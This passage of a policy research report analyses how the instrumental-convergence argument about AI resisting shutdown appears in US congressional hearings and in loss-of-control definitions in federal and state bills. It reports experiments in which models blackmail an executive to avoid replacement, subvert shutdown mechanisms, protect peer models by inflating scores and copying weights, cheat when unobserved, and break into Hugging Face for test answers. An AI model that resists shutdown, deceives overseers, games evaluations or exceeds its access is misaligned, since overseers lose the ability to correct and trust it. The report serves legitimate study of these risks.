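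Successive drafts would show when each idea entered the text. If the first version covered only the government's power to order a shutdown, and the triggers about deceptive or resistant systems appeared a week later, the researcher could look for a meeting, briefing or earlier bill from that week. Comparing the 13 July draft with the introduced text line by line would show whether the sponsors changed anything after the disclosure. The researcher would have to get any earlier versions from the members' offices or from someone the members consulted.

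Interviews could fill in what the drafts leave out. The researcher should interview Lieu's staff, Moran's staff and the endorsing groups separately, and ask them to check their calendars before giving dates, because people who have spent months describing a bill as a response to an incident may come to remember it that way. The questions should cover when Moran joined, who suggested the triggers and whether the office had chosen an introduction date before 21 July. If a staff member says the trigger about resisting shutdown came from a ControlAI briefing, a dated copy of that briefing could confirm it. If the staff member says the wording came from the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the researcher would have to ask that bill's drafters the same questions.

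## Instrumental convergence in hearings and speeches

Nobody said "instrumental convergence" at the Senate hearing of July 2023 or the House hearing of June 2025, although speakers at both discussed AI systems that might resist shutdown. The counts below cover four texts: the spoken record of the 2023 hearing, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024); Russell's written statement for that hearing; Bengio's written statement for it; and the U.S. House of Representatives transcript from 2025.

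| Text | "instrumental convergence" | "self-preservation" | "paperclip" | "loss of control" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate hearing, July 2023, as spoken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bengio's written statement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Russell's written statement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| House hearing, June 2025, as spoken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The searches that returned zero results missed several relevant passages. Bengio wrote of a "survival objective", and a witness in 2025 described a model's attempt "to preserve itself". Russell wrote about a "loss of human control", which an exact search for "loss of control" also misses. Speakers and witnesses used King Midas, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Matrix* instead of the paperclip maximiser.

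Four texts are too few to show that Congress never uses these terms. The counts leave out the other witnesses' written statements and all 2026 hearings. A wider search should include the June 2026 hearing covered in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

### The written case in July 2023

Russell and Bengio came close to the source argument in their written statements. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) explained that machines are intelligent if their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. He called the main danger the King Midas problem, after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. A machine may pursue exactly the objective people gave it, even if that objective is wrong. A more intelligent system could "preempt human interference,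 acquire additional resources" and deceive people to achieve that objective.

One of Russell's footnotes cites Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* among works that describe how people could lose control of AI. Another rejects the idea, familiar from films, that the main worry is machines becoming conscious. His comparison is a chess player who loses to a more competent program.

In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) described a system whose goal "includes or implies" its own survival. Someone might build in that aim deliberately, or the system might work out that it had to stay on to reach the goal people had given it, and come into conflict with anyone who tried to switch it off. He admitted that this might sound like science fiction but called it "sound and real computer science".

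A link near this passage leads to page 483 of a volume on Google Books. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* begins on page 483 of its 2008 conference volume, so Bengio was probably citing it. A citation would be better evidence of where his argument came from than any similarity in wording.

Bengio also devoted a section to the separation of abilities from goals, which is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. He compared giving an AI system a goal to writing a contract with another company, which may understand the spirit of the contract and still exploit a loophole in its wording.

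The table codes both men's written and spoken statements, along with the remarks of Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing.

| Premise | Russell, written | Russell, spoken | Bengio, written | Bengio, spoken | Blumenthal, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC1: the system acts to advance its goals | Stated | Stated | Stated | Absent | Absent |
| IC2: intelligence does not guarantee good goals | Implied | Implied | Stated | Implied | Absent |
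| IC3: the same means help with many goals | Implied | Changed | Changed | Absent | Absent |
| IC4: many agents are likely to pursue them | Changed | Absent | Changed | Absent | Changed |
| IC5: the tendency remains unless designers counteract it | Implied | Absent | Implied | Absent | Changed |
| IC6: pursuing those means can harm people | Stated | Changed | Stated | Absent | Changed |

IC3 is the hardest premise to code. Russell's general claim about more intelligent systems holds only if the same means help with many objectives. Another coder might mark the premise as stated, since "a given objective" can mean any objective. Bengio's version is narrower because it covers only goals that include or imply survival. Both men wrote about what systems can or may do, which is weaker than IC4's claim about what many agents are likely to do. Both also asked for research into safer designs, which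 implies IC5 because it assumes that designers could remove the danger but have not yet done so.

Their opening remarks included much less of the argument. Russell's spoken example was social media algorithms that were trained to maximize clicks and learned to manipulate users. This example involves one goal and one means, and the harm doesn't come from acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. He asked for a kill switch for systems that copy themselves or break into other computers, but did not explain why a system would do either.

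Bengio's written conclusion warned of an AI system that "develops strategies to achieve its objectives" that conflict with human values. In the spoken version he left out "to achieve its objectives", the phrase that explained why the system would develop those strategies. The third witness, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, mentioned that his written testimony covered the threat from autonomous systems, then used his opening remarks to discuss biological weapons.

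### What the senators repeated

Blumenthal had read the written statements before the hearing. He repeated Russell's joke that aliens had emailed to announce their arrival and humanity had sent an out-of-office reply. He also retold Russell's story about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933.

Less of the reasoning survived in Blumenthal's remark, which expressed fear of a device that is "in effect, programmed to resist any turning off". Deliberate programming was one of Bengio's two possibilities, but only the other, in which a system works out for itself that it must stay on, expresses instrumental convergence. Blumenthal's wording also reverses IC5. Omohundro thought the tendency would be present unless designers removed it, whereas a programmed device resists because somebody made it do so. The words "in effect" leave some room for Omohundro's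 version.

What a law needs to require depends on why AI systems might resist shutdown. If they did so only when someone programmed them to, Congress could forbid developers to do that. But if resistance can arise from an ordinary goal, developers also have to test for behavior they never intended.

Later in the hearing, Blumenthal imagined a superhuman AI that could "on its own" develop a pandemic virus, decide that Joe Biden should not be the next president, or contaminate Washington's water supply. He did not say what goal any of these acts would serve.

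The witnesses' proposals gained more support than the arguments behind them. Blumenthal asked whether the law should require "safety brakes", and Amodei agreed that it should. This was Microsoft's term for something like the duty Russell proposed, to be able to terminate a system. All three witnesses supported mandatory incident reporting. Two years later, Blumenthal and Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, introduced a bill covering shutdown mechanisms and loss of control. The testimony may have influenced that bill, though both senators had heard from many other people by then.

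The other three senators who spoke had different concerns. Hawley most feared that two or three corporations would control AI, so for him "control" meant who owned the technology. Klobuchar asked about election fakes and scams, and Blackburn about privacy and musicians' income. *Partial Transcript of Recent Senate Hearing Discussing AI X-Risk*, an EA Forum post, collects the passages related to extinction, so someone who relied on it would see little of this. A collection of hearings built from such posts would exaggerate how much time Congress spends on extinction risk.

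### An experiment to cite

The argument also reached the Senate through an organization with close ties to the forums. In December 2023, senators invited Malo Bourgon to a forum on "doomsday scenarios". Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023) argues that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. Participants could submit up to five pages, far more than a witness can read aloud in a few minutes.

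In another statement to the Senate, Bengio acknowledged a limit to how confident anyone could be about dangers that nobody had reproduced in a laboratory. By June 2025, witnesses had laboratory results to describe.

At that month's House hearing on competition with China, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a test of the company's model Claude Opus 4. Researchers had it act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace the model and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair, which Clark described as "an attempt to preserve itself". He added that models from every major AI company behaved similarly in tests, that the situation was extreme, and that nobody had yet seen such behavior in the real world.

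Two members repeated the findings more dramatically. One of them, Krishnamoorthi, described a related Anthropic experiment in which an AI called Alex could let a man called Kyle die. He said Alex "chose to save itself and, essentially, kill the human". Clark answered that models "sometimes" take such actions in extreme test scenarios. Krishnamoorthi said, "So the answer is yes," and Clark agreed.

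Representative Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, emphasized that he was describing an experiment. But he said the model had tried to avoid shutdown "despite clear instructions to the contrary", which was not part of Clark's account. That detail sounds more like a separate experiment by the nonprofit Palisade Research, so Dunn may have combined the two. He worried that his own computer could turn on him and use his banking data.

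Neither member said how staying switched on would help a model with anything else. Under the codebook, IC3 is absent from their accounts and from Clark's. Clark's remark about other companies' models is a changed form of IC4, because he described what several models did in tests, whereas Bostrom argued that many agents would pursue certain means because those means are useful.

An experiment has advantages in a hearing because a legislator can ask how often the behavior occurred and a sceptic can try to repeat the test. But it is also easier to dismiss as contrived. A company that fixes the behavior in one scenario may also appear to have answered the whole argument, even though Omohundro's reasoning would still apply to a new model with a different goal.

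### *The Matrix* and the race with China

Four of the 14 members who spoke at the 2025 hearing raised the possibility of AI escaping human control: Krishnamoorthi, Dunn, Tokuda and Moran. Krishnamoorthi illustrated this outcome with a clip from *The Matrix*, but his description did not link the machines' rebellion to a goal that people had given them.

Krishnamoorthi presented the film as a warning about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that meets or exceeds human abilities and can act without human intervention. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, TheZvi quotes Peter Wildeford's observation that Krishnamoorthi was treating a machine uprising as a literal possibility. The piece also appeared on LessWrong, where readers could see how Congress was discussing their subject.

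Krishnamoorthi then turned from the film to China. He said it was trying to dominate AGI, "which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us at every turn". Whether "which" refers to China or to its AI, the threat now comes from a hostile government's aims. "Inevitably" is also much stronger than IC4's "likely".

The original argument applies to systems built in any country. If staying on helps with almost any goal, an American system and a Chinese one have the same reason to resist shutdown. Clark's report of similar behavior in models from every major company fits that view. But he also told the committee, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." When Dunn asked whether he should worry, Clark said no, because American companies study such behavior and publish the results. He said the same behavior in a Chinese model might stay hidden.

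One could defend Clark's distinction on the grounds that IC5 allows for designers who counteract the tendency, and some developers may work harder at this than others. Clark said that the Chinese company DeepSeek tested its models for agreement with Communist Party doctrine and did no other safety work. If so, Chinese systems would be more dangerous in practice, but this argument concerns developers' precautions and would apply equally to a careless American company.

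Tokuda's question was closer to the original argument because it included the United States. After asking about China and Russia, she asked whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Her time had run out, so she requested written answers, but the transcript contains none. She treated a loss of control as possible but gave no reason why it would happen.

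Beall also treated the danger as common to all countries. He distinguished a commercial race with China from a second race, "humanity against time", to prepare for superintelligence. His case for the risk of losing control relied on the authority of Nobel and Turing Award winners. When Moran asked for a red line, Beall chose the point at which a system could "build itself and build its successors". This is Good's idea of self-improvement rather than instrumental convergence. Clark connected the two ideas by saying that nobody would want an AI to design its own successor if it occasionally tries blackmail.

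Transformer judged that the hearing focused on beating China but also dealt seriously with safety. The rivalry with China probably helped get the argument heard at all, since this committee exists to deal with the Chinese Communist Party. It also gave members a reason to want American companies to move faster. Representative Dusty Johnson said the testimony had probably scared many of his colleagues, then asked how much safety work might slow the country down.

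### From a means to a motive

In the source argument, survival is useful to a system because it helps the system achieve some other goal. The phrase "chose to save itself" makes survival the goal. The change is easy to miss because both versions predict that a machine may resist shutdown. But once the work is finished, a system that stayed on only to complete it has no further reason to resist, while one whose goal is survival still does.

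Transformer summarized Anthropic's research as showing that models would use deception and blackmail "to achieve their goals", which presents the behavior as a means to an end. Clark said that Claude was trying to preserve itself, which leaves out any further goal. His phrase may describe that test accurately, but a listener who hears only the phrase will not learn the argument for expecting similar behavior from systems with other goals.

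Bengio described how a person could simply instruct a powerful AI system to make self-preservation its main goal. He stressed that a system could cause harm without hating anyone. The danger in his example comes from a human instruction, but instrumental convergence explains why the same danger might arise without one.

Self-preservation had appeared in a legislative text by June 2026. Sherman's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed that Congress support research to control AI systems' ability to develop "self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication", or their own goals and objectives. The amendment was a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion that would impose no duties.

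Brad Sherman, a Democratic representative from California, listed self-preservation among traits that make a machine sound like a person. The source argument does not require the other traits. Omohundro's chess robot is not self-aware or ambitious, and people chose its goal. Researchers who looked only for machines that develop their own goals could overlook a system that resists shutdown to carry out the task its owner gave it.

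### Hearings and panels in 2026

On 16 April 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable, "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report on Rep. Dave Min's website, covers the discussion but is not a transcript, so it cannot be used for word counts. Rep. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race meant that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us."

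Crane raised the prediction of extinction and Atkinson rejected it, but the report doesn't show either man giving any of the premises behind it. Atkinson still wanted the government to fund safety research, because people need to know much more about how the models work. So a speaker can reject the prediction and support some of the same policies as those who make it.

Representative John McGuire of Virginia worried instead that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it judged the action immoral. A commander might well call this a loss of control, but the system would be acting on a moral judgment rather than protecting itself or gathering resources. A search for "control" or "refuse" could wrongly group his remark with the argument for instrumental convergence.

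Later that month, researchers on Sanders's panel reportedly warned that autonomous agents posed a greater control risk than chatbots. This would fit Carlsmith's focus on systems that plan and act. The source, Citizen Portal's *Researchers on Sanders panel* (2026), is AI-written and includes a warning that it may contain errors, so a coder should check the video before assigning any premise to a speaker.

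By July, legislators could point to an incident outside the laboratory. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that an OpenAI system had "gone rogue" during testing. "Rogue" suggests a rebellion, but the models had broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test. Using harmful means to complete a task is closer to the source argument than a machine's wish to survive is. Lieu compared the model to a student trying to finish homework, which keeps the link between means and goal but covers only one goal.

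The incident also gave experts a new subject for their briefings. The Next Web suggested that if senators left Sanders's private September briefing thinking about unpredictable agents, the next hearing could differ from the one companies had prepared for. But even if the agenda changed, senators could ask many more questions about rogue agents without anyone explaining why different goals might lead to the same behavior.

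### What the experiments found

Palisade's experiments tested shutdown more directly than the blackmail scenario did. The researchers, quoted in CleanTechnica's *AI Shows Evidence Of Self-Preservation Behavior* (2025), reported that leading models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task, even when explicitly instructed not to interfere with it. The highest reported rate was 97 percent.

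In 2026, researchers at the University of California studied what they called peer preservation. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), models raised the scores of poorly performing AI systems to save them from shutdown. They also disabled shutdown mechanisms and copied another model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to other servers. Some cheated in their grading only when they thought nobody was watching.

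Dunn also raised experiments on "sleeper agents" in 2025. These are models that behave normally until a word or phrase triggers different behavior. Clark said that one of his company's teams would need about a month to test a model for this. The research he described shows how hard a hidden tendency can be to find, but because people had planted the behavior deliberately, it isn't evidence about whether ordinary goals would produce such a tendency.

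### Convergence, imitation or prompting

Palisade's result looks most like instrumental convergence. The models interfered with shutdown while they still had a task to finish, much as Russell's robot would resist being switched off before it had fetched the coffee. But one such task cannot show that resisting shutdown would help with a wide range of goals. Clark's point that models from every major company behaved alike cannot show this either, because companies train their models on much of the same text, which could produce the same habits.

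The peer preservation results fit imitation better than instrumental convergence. The researchers suggested that models may have learned from human writing to protect others, including strangers, and also suggested "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" (Fortune, 2026). Instrumental convergence can explain why a system would save itself to finish its work, but saving a different model usually wouldn't help with that work unless the system expected help in return.

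The prompt may also lead the model to play a role. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who worked on the study, told Fortune that peer preservation "was not mentioned in the prompt at all". That rules out a direct instruction, but the situation could still have acted as a hint, because a scenario in which a colleague faces deletion and can easily be rescued resembles many stories in the models' training text. The blackmail test is open to the same objection, since the emails supplied both a threat and a secret to use against the person responsible.

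A better experiment would change one thing at a time. Suppose a model disables its shutdown mechanism in 40 of 100 runs when shutdown would interrupt its task, but in only 5 of 100 when the task is already complete. That difference would suggest that the model avoids shutdown in order to finish its task. If the figures were 40 and 38, imitation of a survival instinct or a hint in the scenario would better explain the behavior. Repeating the test with many unrelated tasks would show whether the pattern holds across goals, as IC3 requires. Researchers could also remove the names, affairs and villains from the scenario to see how much of the behavior depended on the story.

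Russell gave senators both main explanations in 2023. He applied instrumental convergence to systems with fixed objectives, but wrote that language models may absorb human goals, such as becoming rich and powerful, because they learn by imitating people. His example was a Microsoft chatbot that repeatedly declared its love for a journalist and urged him to leave his wife. At the 2025 hearing, nobody asked which explanation applied to the blackmail.

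Knowing why a model resists shutdown would help developers choose a remedy. If models resist because they imitate people, different training text might reduce the behavior. If they resist because staying on helps them complete their tasks, the behavior could return whenever someone gives a capable system a new goal. A law that requires a working off switch would be useful in either case.

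## Loss of control in United States bills

A law that requires an off switch, or a report when control fails, has to specify which events it covers. Legislators in Washington, California and New York have done this in at least six ways. S. 2938, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, and the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 both define a "loss-of-control scenario". The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), also from July, and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) list "loss of control" among reportable events but don't define it. California's earlier Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act don't use the term as a category, but the "safety incidents" they list include some of the same events.

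The table uses the Kill Switch draft stamped 13 July, the FRONTIER text of 22 July and the RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025.

| | S. 2938 | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | SB 53 | SB 1047 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended goal | Enough by itself | The core of the definition | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Disobeyed instruction | Enough by itself | An example, in high-stakes settings | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Only as behavior no user requested |
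| Subverted shutdown | Enough by itself | An example, and also a separate incident | Only if the model deceives its developer | Only if the model deceives its developer | As a critical failure of controls |
| Deception | Separate incident | Separate incident | Separate incident | Separate incident | Not mentioned |
| Harm needed for loss of control | None, except in one of seven alternatives | None | None | Death or bodily injury | Evidence of a higher risk of critical harm |
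| Testing exemption | None | All structured testing | For deception only | For deception only | None |
| Duty triggered | None for the developer; government tests measure the likelihood | Report within 15 days; possible shutdown order | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |

Unlike the International AI Safety Report, none of the six requires the loss of control to be irreversible or extremely costly to reverse. Under most of them, a company would have to report an incident even if an engineer restored control within a minute. Legislators have a practical reason to omit this requirement, since a reporting duty that began only after an irreversible loss would come too late to help. The legal texts are therefore closer to LC4, the premise that some systems will seek power in unintended ways, than to LC5, the premise that humanity could permanently lose power.

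### Seven alternatives in S. 2938

S. 2938 joins seven alternatives with "or". An AI system is in a loss-of-control scenario if it:

1. acts contrary to its instructions or programming
2. deviates from rules that its designers or operators set
3. alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorization
4. operates beyond its intended scope
5. pursues goals its designers or operators did not intend
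6. subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
7. "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity"

Only the seventh alternative mentions harm. If an airline tells its chatbot never to discuss other airlines and the chatbot mentions one, it has deviated from an operator's rule. That satisfies the second alternative, even though the chatbot has no hidden aim and the airline can correct it by adding a line to its instructions. The fifth and sixth alternatives are much closer to the research argument, but they carry no more weight in the definition than the second.

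A court might read the list more narrowly. The word "otherwise" in the last alternative could suggest that the first six also concern unpredictable and harmful behavior. The Supreme Court has also limited a broad definition by the ordinary meaning of the term it defines. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), it refused to treat a woman who had put irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle as a user of chemical weapons, although the words of the statute seemed to cover her. But courts usually follow a statutory definition when its meaning is clear, and "deviates from rules" is fairly clear.

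The definition's breadth matters less than it would in a reporting law, because no duty in S. 2938 begins when a developer loses control. Any developer that trains a system with more than 10^26 computing operations must join the federal testing program, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The breadth is still a problem for the testing itself, because the program measures how likely "adverse AI incidents" are for each system, and the definition helps determine what is measured. A chatbot that breaks a formatting rule once in 1,000 answers has a better than 99.99 percent chance of breaking it at least once in 10,000. By that measure, nearly every system would be almost certain to have a loss-of-control scenario, and the figure could not be used to distinguish a chatbot that makes formatting errors from one that disables its off switch.

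The definition is partly defensible because the stated purpose of S. 2938 is to give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights" before it regulates, and minor disobedience might be an early sign of something worse. The testers could publish a separate rate for each alternative in the definition. But the Energy Department would have to propose standards and licensing requirements within 360 days of enactment. If it reused the definition in those requirements, an AI system breaking a minor rule could affect whether a company was allowed to release it.

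### The unintended goal in the Kill Switch Act

Lieu's draft appears to rework the same list. It keeps the label "loss-of-control scenario" but moves the unintended goal from fifth place to the opening words, so to qualify, a system must pursue a goal its developer or operator did not intend. It then gives three of the other alternatives as examples, in their original order: disobeying instructions, altering operational rules and subverting shutdown. The draft limits disobedience to critical infrastructure "or another high-stakes context". It drops the alternatives of deviating from rules, exceeding the intended scope and behaving unpredictably, and adds a system that gains unauthorized access to its own model weights.

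The two definitions share at most about four consecutive words, so a search for copied text would probably miss the connection. The shared label and the order of the examples are better evidence of it. The drafters could also have worked from a third text, such as a campaign group's model bill, that already combined these elements.

The definition puts the unintended goal first, which brings it much closer to Carlsmith's argument about systems with faulty objectives. But the definition does not require the system to seek power. The electricity system that supplies only one of two towns during storms would qualify if its objective was faulty, even if operators could easily correct it.

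The definition may also be too narrow, because instrumental convergence applies to intended goals as well. If a company tells a system to keep a factory running, the system might disable its own off switch to do so. The company intended the goal but not the means. The draft lists subverting shutdown as an example, but it introduces its examples with the word "including", so a court could read them as examples of pursuing an unintended goal and require such a goal in every case.

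The AI Kill Switch Act closes most of this gap with a wider category, the "covered incident", which includes loss-of-control scenarios and any sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, whatever the system's goal. The factory system would fall under the sabotage clause if it resisted an instruction to shut down. It is less clear whether the clause would apply if the system disabled the switch before anyone tried to use it.

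Roll Call reported that Lieu's reason for the bill was to prevent "catastrophic harm", but the draft's definition of a loss-of-control scenario does not require that anyone be hurt. Of the incidents the draft covers, only unintended conduct has a harm threshold, which is at least ten deaths or at least $100 million in economic damage. The Homeland Security secretary could therefore order a shutdown after a harmless event, although the action would have to be proportionate. A stricter threshold would prevent needless orders but would also make the government wait for casualties before using an emergency power.

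A company would have 15 days to report an incident that might justify an immediate shutdown, so the government would often need to learn about it some other way to use the emergency power in time.

The testing exemption appears in the definitions of both a loss-of-control scenario and a covered incident. Developers deliberately provoke bad behavior in tests, and if every provoked failure could bring a federal order, they would have reason to test less. But the draft exempts "other structured testing" without requiring the test to stay contained. The draft could keep the benefit and remove most of the risk by exempting only behavior that never leaves the test environment.

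### A reportable event without a definition

The FRONTIER Act lists loss of control as one of four "critical safety incidents". The other three are unauthorized access to model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and deception that a model uses to get around its developer's controls. The bill defines 22 terms, including "property" and "model weight", but not loss of control. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, repeats the phrase without explaining it.

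Courts would have to use the ordinary meaning. That would exclude the airline chatbot, which is an advantage over S. 2938, but it would not settle whether a company has lost control if a model ignores one command to stop and obeys the next, or if the model keeps working normally but nobody can tell why it made a decision. A developer that guesses wrongly could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day and could reasonably complain that the law gave it no clear warning.

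Andrew Freedman, a supporter of the bill, argued for licensed outside verifiers who could keep their methods up to date, because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than the law. His remarks appear on Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases. Freedman heads Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI systems. The same reasoning might justify leaving "loss of control" undefined in the bill, since a regulator could publish examples of what counts and revise them. The bill directs the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set up the reporting system, but its rulemaking section does not specifically mention defining the term.

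The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also covers a model "evading control" of its developer or user, but only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Large developers must plan for losses of control on that scale, while every developer of a frontier model must report losses of control of any size. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm, but objects that the government could still act only on large events.

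Sponsors described this duty differently. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the model that had just escaped its developer's test environment and said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Her statement supports reporting an escape even when nobody is hurt. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, instead promised timely reports of "serious safety incidents", although the bill does not limit loss of control to serious cases.

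Critics doubted that reporting would be enough. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a coalition letter to Senate leaders. ARI (2026) and its co-signers accused AI companies of not being fully open about "loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models", though the letter does not define loss of control either. They asked for binding safety standards written by the government instead of the companies. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, but also Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, so by then the term had spread well beyond groups founded to study AI risk.

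The July bill covers unreleased models and would require incident reports to indicate whether the incident involved internal use. Large developers would still write their own safety frameworks, subject to federal minimum requirements and outside audits.

ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* had already raised a related objection, that whistleblowers had no way to report violations. The Act does let any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident, and an employee could presumably use that channel. But the Under Secretary must review reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public. An employee whose company had ignored its own safety framework would also have no incident to report until something went wrong.

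The coverage rules create another gap. The Under Secretary could raise the computing power threshold for a "frontier" model but could not lower it by regulation. If developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power, some of those models could fall outside the reporting duty. The Kill Switch draft is more flexible because the Homeland Security secretary would update its coverage definitions every year.

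### Wording shared by state and federal texts

The FRONTIER Act's list of incidents almost certainly comes from California's SB 53, which lists the same four incidents in the same order under the same name, "critical safety incident". The two definitions of catastrophic risk also share more than 30 consecutive words. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, which could explain the similar policies but not the shared wording.

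SB 53 requires a report of loss of control "causing death or bodily injury". The most important change in the FRONTIER Act is that it omits this condition. It also removes the injury requirement from the item on model weights. A developer whose model escaped without causing physical harm would have to report it under the federal bill but not under that part of the Californian law. Comparing the July text with the June discussion draft would show whether the change came late.

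House drafting style hides some of the copying. Where SB 53 repeats "frontier developer", the federal text usually has "such developer", which breaks up long matches. The two versions of the item on deception mean nearly the same thing, but their longest shared run is only about nine words. A search for ten-word sequences would miss that item and find the one on model weights.

The July text also contains traces of an earlier version. Its definitions are numbered, but several cross-references use letters. For example, it refers to "subsection (t) of section 2" for the definition of a substantial modification, which is number 20 in the list, and T is the twentieth letter. The other mismatched references to definitions follow the same pattern. Somebody evidently converted a lettered list into a numbered one and didn't update these references. California's code letters its definitions, but so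 do many other documents, so the letters don't identify who wrote the earlier draft.

The 72-hour deadline has a different origin. SB 1047 counted the 72 hours from when a developer learned "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. California's governor vetoed the bill, but its wording entered New York law a year later through the RAISE Act and reappears in the FRONTIER Act, a federal proposal. The 72-hour limit alone would be weak evidence of this borrowing, because a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure sets the same limit.

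SB 1047 and the Kill Switch draft also both cover models whose training would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing, and both direct someone to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Two drafters might have thought of these sensible provisions separately, so the overlap is weaker evidence than the FRONTIER Act's long matches.

The June draft borrowed from state law but would also override some of it. It included what Future of Privacy Forum describes as a three-year preemption of state laws specifically regulating AI model development. DLA Piper warned that the clause could displace three state laws on frontier developers. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed but judged it "net-negative as written" because of its sweeping preemption.

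ARI made the same complaint about the July bill. Obernolte's office defended a uniform national standard, saying it would prevent a patchwork of state rules. For loss of control, replacing California's rule with the FRONTIER Act's would strengthen the reporting duty, because reports would be required even if no one is injured and must be filed within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The objection is stronger for other provisions and for future state laws that might go further.

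### Four hard cases

The table shows how each text applies to four cases, assuming the system and its developer are large enough for the law to cover. For S. 2938, "yes" means only that the event fits the definition, since no report would follow.

| Case | S. 2938 | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | SB 53 | SB 1047 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot ignores a formatting instruction | Yes | No, unless the setting is high-stakes | No | No | No |
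| A model copies its own weights to an outside server | Yes | Probably, outside testing | Yes, as exfiltration | Only if someone is injured, or under the deception item | Yes, if it raises the risk of critical harm |
| A system attacks a hospital because a criminal told it to | Only if it broke its designer's rules | Not as loss of control, but possibly as another incident | Only if the harm is catastrophic | Only if the harm is catastrophic | Possibly, as unauthorized use |
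| The July 2026 escape from a test | Yes | Doubtful | Probably | Probably not | Arguable |

If an operator asks for plain text and a chatbot replies in bullet points, only S. 2938 clearly counts this as loss of control. Under the Kill Switch draft, the answer could depend on the setting. A hospital system that ignored a required layout for drug doses, for example, would be disobeying an instruction in a high-stakes context. But it would have no unintended goal, so the draft would cover it only if matching one of the draft's examples is enough by itself.

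The Kill Switch draft names a system's unauthorized access to its own weights, which the system would normally need in order to copy them. The FRONTIER Act covers such copying under its item on exfiltration, which does not specify who takes the weights. Theft by a foreign spy and escape by the model would have the same label, so the annual count that the Under Secretary sends to Congress could combine two very different problems. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act refer to both the "theft" and the "escape" of weights, which at least separates the two in words. If an engineer authorized the copy as a backup, none of the texts should treat it as an incident.

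Researchers would call it misuse when an AI system carries out a cyberattack on a criminal operator's orders. The bills' definitions are hard to apply here because the developer and the operator want different things. S. 2938 covers deviation from rules set by "designers or operators", so a system that obeys the criminal might still break its designer's ban on cyberattacks. In the Kill Switch draft, a goal "not intended by the developer or operator" most naturally means one that neither intended, and the criminal intended this attack. But the draft has a separate item on deadly or costly conduct unintended by "a developer or operator", which could include conduct that only one of them intended. A hospital attack that killed ten people could then count as a covered incident without being a loss of control.

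The Kill Switch draft's exemption for red-teaming and "other structured testing" may have stopped applying when OpenAI's models got out of their test environment in July, because the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment". But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the test was still running.

It is also unclear whether the models had an unintended goal. OpenAI wanted them to solve the test, and they were apparently trying to get the answers. A court could describe breaking into another company as an unintended goal or as a forbidden means to an intended one. The second description is closer to instrumental convergence but fits the draft's definition less well.

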